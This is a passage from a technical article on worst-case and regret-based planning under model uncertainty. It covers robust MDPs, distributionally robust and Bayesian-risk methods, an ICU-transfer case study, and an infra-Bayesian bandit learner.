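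The $\sqrt T$ algorithms are also far too slow to run on a problem of this size. For a million episodes, the November algorithm would need more than $10^{595}$ tables. Appel and Kosoy's proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable policy exists, but gives no efficient way to find it. If the learner can see the opponent's actions, a 2020 polynomial-time algorithm by Xie and colleagues achieves $\sqrt T$ regret. Liu and colleagues left open in November 2026 whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match that rate when the actions are hidden.

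## What planning for the worst case gains and costs

The learners in the previous section aim for the minimax value, and robust planners compute it. A policy that achieves this value can still be a poor choice. Suppose a learner has to commit to one of two arms. The safe arm has an average reward of 0.4, and the other arm's average reward is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Under the worst-case rule, the learner chooses the safe arm because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and forgoes an average reward of 0.5 if the other arm's average is 0.9.

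### Worst loss and worst regret

A rival rule minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is a policy's expected loss minus that of the best policy for the true kernel:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\Big[V_P^{\pi}-\min_{\pi'}V_P^{\pi'}\Big].$$

This regret is for a fixed plan over a single run, while the regrets in earlier sections add up over many episodes of learning. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) credits the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951. In the example, the safe arm's worst regret is 0.5 and the other arm's is 0.1, so a learner following the regret rule chooses the other arm. A learner that can randomise can lower its worst regret to 0.083 by choosing the safe arm with probability 1/6.

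The two rules also lead to different choices for the tigers. The robust planner manages the population every year, but if the annual extinction risk without management is only 0.08, the resulting loss is 1.59 higher than necessary. Doing nothing is never more than 0.65 worse than the better plan, so the regret rule selects it. Which rule is appropriate depends on whether the group needs to limit its total loss or the loss it could have avoided. Doing nothing has a worst-case loss of 6.43, and if that is unacceptable, a small regret doesn't justify the choice.

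Adding an option that the regret rule never takes can also change its choice. Suppose the uncertain arm gives a reward of either 0.3 or 0.9, and we add a third arm that gives 0.85 in the first case and 0 in the second. The uncertain arm's worst regret rises to 0.55, the safe arm's stays at 0.5, and the new arm's is 0.9, so the regret rule switches to the safe arm. The worst-case rule takes the safe arm with or without the third arm.

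Regret is also harder to compute. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, propose a recursion that adds up how much worse each action in a run is than the best one available, with nature picking a model at every step to make the sum large. They present the result as exact for (s,a)-rectangular sets, but it can be too high even there. Suppose going right costs 0.5, and going left leads to a choice between two actions that each cost 0 or 1. The plan "go left, then take the first action" has a regret of at most 1. The recursion gives 1.5 because it adds 0.5 for going left, assuming both actions cost 1,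 then 1 for taking the first action, assuming it costs 1 and the second costs 0.

For sets that are not (s,a)-rectangular, the recursion gives only an upper bound, which Rigter and colleagues tighten by allowing the model to change only every $n$ steps. In simulated rescue missions and in glider missions based on real ocean forecasts, their plans generally had lower worst regret than robust plans. Their method minimises worst regret, so this result shows that the approximation works but not that regret is the better objective.

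If the true model becomes known just before the run, a planner can prepare several policies in advance and pick one then. Lutz and colleagues found that, across their benchmarks, adding a second policy gave the largest reduction in worst-case regret, often bringing it almost to zero.

### Is the rule too cautious, or the set?

A common objection to worst-case planning is that it produces conservative policies. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes this objection, and Rigter and colleagues add that rectangular sets make the problem worse by letting every parameter take its worst value at once. A planner can fix this second problem by changing the set, without giving up worst-case planning.

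One remedy is to use an s-rectangular set, in which nature's choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions in one state. Ou and Bi explain that nature must then commit before it sees the action. At the fork in the first section, the learner can therefore toss a coin to choose its action, which lowers the worst-case expected loss from 1 to ½ per fork.

The uncertainty set can also shrink as data accumulate. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and Mannor (2020) estimate a transition kernel from each past episode and plan for the worst distribution over kernels within a chosen Wasserstein radius of these estimates. With a suitable radius, the policy's average performance on new kernels from the same source is, with high probability, at least as good as the computed worst-case value. The radius goes to zero with more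 data, but slowly. In their theorem, halving it takes about $2^{SA}$ times as much data for $S$ states and $A$ actions, or 16 times as much for two states and two actions and about a million times as much for ten states and two actions.

The planner may also know how likely different parts of the set are. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this knowledge with nested sets, each with its own level of confidence, and minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution over kernels that respects them. Suppose the uncertain arm's average certainly lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and lies between 0.5 and 0.8 with probability at least 0.9. The worst distribution then gives an expected reward of

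$$0.9\cdot0.5+0.1\cdot0.3=0.48,$$

and the planner takes this arm instead of the safe one. Xu and Mannor show that such problems reduce to ordinary robust MDPs with a single set, which in this example is the interval from 0.48 to 0.81. An infra-Bayesian learner does the same calculation if its prior gives 0.9 to the law with the narrow interval and 0.1 to the law with the wide one. Its caution therefore depends on its prior as well as on the worst-case rule.

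### A comparison on small datasets

Ignoring uncertainty has its own systematic drawback, known as the optimizer's curse. The policy that looks best under estimated probabilities tends to be one whose estimates are too favourable, so on average it performs worse than predicted. Ou and Bi note that in sequential problems this error persists through the whole planning period.

*Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2025) compares several ways of handling unknown parameters in a path-planning problem. The paper's own method keeps a posterior distribution over the parameters and updates it during the run. At each step it minimises a risk measure, such as the average cost over the worst 20% of the posterior. Lin and Zhou drew 200 datasets, computed a plan from each, and evaluated the plans on the true system.

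| Plan | Mean cost, 10 data points | Mean of worst 5%, 10 data points | Mean cost, 1,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the estimated probabilities | 82.59 | 94.10 | 64.31 |
| Distributionally robust | 79.43 | 81.64 | 65.22 |
| Bayesian, average cost | 70.06 | 85.72 | 64.15 |
| Bayesian risk, worst 20% | 66.02 | 79.97 | 65.17 |
| Bayesian risk, worst 5% | 67.51 | 75.67 | 65.18 |

With ten data points, the robust plan was slightly better on average than the plan that trusted the estimates, and much better in the worst cases. With 1,000 points, it was slightly worse on average, and the choice of method hardly mattered. When data were scarce, the Bayesian-risk plans were better than the robust plan on both measures. Part of this advantage comes from learning along the way, which the robust plan doesn't do. Even the Bayesian plan that minimises average cost, with no extra caution,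 had a mean cost 9 points lower than the robust plan's. But the Bayesian-risk plans took about 40 times as long to compute.

### Breaking ties

Sometimes a planner can do better outside the worst case without weakening its guarantee. If another arm gives a reward between 0.4 and 0.9, its worst case equals that of the safe arm, so a robust planner ranks the two equally. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) break such ties by dominance in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. They prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has an optimal robust policy that no other policy strictly dominates.

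To find one, their algorithm computes all the optimal robust policies, then keeps those that do best under the most favourable kernel. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values improve as the kernel moves away from the worst case.

Standard software doesn't look for the better of two actions that have the same worst case. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a widely used tool for analysing MDPs, on a grid where a robot has two actions for moving in each direction. One slips with a fixed probability $p$ and the other with a probability of at most $p$, so their worst cases are the same. When the model file listed the fixed-probability action first, PRISM chose the better action in only 21% to 23% of states. A second pass over the tied actions raised this to 100% and at most about doubled the running time.

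The method helps only with exact ties. The agent still chooses the safe arm over one that yields between 0.39 and 0.9, and Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

### Transferring patients to intensive care

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) tested robust planning on hospital data in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*. Patients on a general ward sometimes deteriorate suddenly and need an emergency transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU). Transferring them earlier can save lives, but it fills beds that others may need. The state in the paper's MDP is a severity score from 1 to 10, which hospitals in the dataset updated every six hours. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from 174,632 of the 296,381 hospitalisations in their data, which came from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals.

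Under their assumptions, both the robust policy and the nominal policy, which is computed as if the estimates were exact, transfer every patient whose score is at or above a threshold. The robust threshold is never higher than the nominal one. For the estimated model, the nominal policy transfers patients who score 6 or more and the robust policy transfers those who score 5 or more, which raises the share of patients transferred early from 10.2% to 27.1%.

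They then simulated the whole hospital. When they drew transition probabilities at random from the 95% confidence intervals, mortality changed by at most 8.8% relative to the nominal estimate. Under the worst transition probabilities in a narrow set, where a few common factors drive the risks at all scores, mortality rose by 18% to 23%. It rose by 40% to 50% under the worst cases in a looser set of the same kind and in an (s,a)-rectangular set. Random sensitivity checks can therefore miss a serious risk. But mortality rose under every threshold policy, including the robust one, so the main result shows how sensitive the hospital is to small errors, not that robust planning prevents the extra deaths.

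Whether a robust policy transfers more patients depends on the objective. Suppose the hospital wants to minimize mortality while keeping average ICU occupancy below 72%. Under the nominal estimates it would choose threshold 5, but the worst kernel in the narrow set raises occupancy at that threshold to 74.0%. To stay below the limit even in that case, it would choose threshold 6, where worst-case occupancy is 71.9%. The robust choice is then to transfer fewer patients, the reverse of the robust recommendation for a single patient, because the single-patient model has no limit on beds.

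These results come from simulations, and the study did not compare the nominal and robust policies on patients. Some transition probabilities in the worst kernels also lay outside the confidence intervals, usually by small amounts.

### The first infra-Bayesian learner

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. It handles problems that have no states and finitely many outcomes. At each step, the program computes the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a grid of candidates, draws an action from the best policy, and updates its set of a-measures. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and prior as a Bayesian learner. The two learners behaved identically in four two-armed bandits with matched random numbers.

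The first test of worst-case behaviour is a bandit whose reward probabilities may change at every step. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian learner always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. The Bayesian learners were each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and those certain that arm 1 was better pulled arm 1. Their worst-case regret was higher because of these priors. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull arm 2.

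They describe staying with arm 2 as correct even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be setting a trap. But staying isn't necessary if the aim is a good long-run average. The infra-bandit learner described earlier usually plays the arm with the best average so far, so it would switch to arm 1 and still average at least about 0.4 in the long run.

The second test is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right with probability $\alpha$. With prizes of 1 and 10, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The program chose correctly both above and below this threshold. It had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test shows that it can handle an environment that depends on its policy, but doesn't test learning or caution.

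### The trap bandit

In the last and most informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but treats "safe or risky" as a single ambiguous hypothesis. The Bayesian learners assign a probability to the world being risky. The greedy version always takes the action with the highest expected reward, while Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Regret is measured against a learner that knows the true world.

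| True share of risky worlds | Learner | Prior probability of risky | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
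| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then has an expected regret of $0.01\cdot1000-0.4=9.6$. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian learner typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian learner gave up 0.4 on 99 of its 100 pulls.

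Correcting this excess of caution through experience is slow and potentially dangerous. A learner needs about 300 pulls without a catastrophe to collect evidence of 20 to 1 against a 1% risk per pull, and if the risk is real, each of those pulls could cause a catastrophe.

Avoiding the higher-reward arm lowers reward by 0.4 per pull in a safe world and raises it by 9.6 in a risky one, so it is better on average if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The regret rule leads to the same choice here because the possible losses are so unequal. A greedy Bayesian that gives a risky world a 50% prior probability should also avoid the arm and behave much like the infra-Bayesian learner, including in safe worlds. The greedy Bayesian that failed had a prior of 1% when the true probability was 99%.

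The experiment therefore shows that a Bayesian learner can perform badly with a wrong prior when a mistake is catastrophic and evidence arrives slowly, and that a worst-case rule can protect a learner without an estimate of the risk. Both learners' hypotheses included the safe and the risky world, so the experiment doesn't show that Bayesian averaging fails when the true world is missing from the hypotheses, which is the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism. The infra-Bayesian learner's protection also came from a design choice. If it had treated "safe" and "risky" as separate laws and given the risky one a prior of 0.01, it would have made the same mistakes as the greedy Bayesian.

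Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows linearly. Their next goal is to handle decisions over several steps. Until a program can do that, experiments can't test the parts of the theory that distinguish it from a cautious bandit algorithm, such as learning which law holds while earlier actions affect later states.
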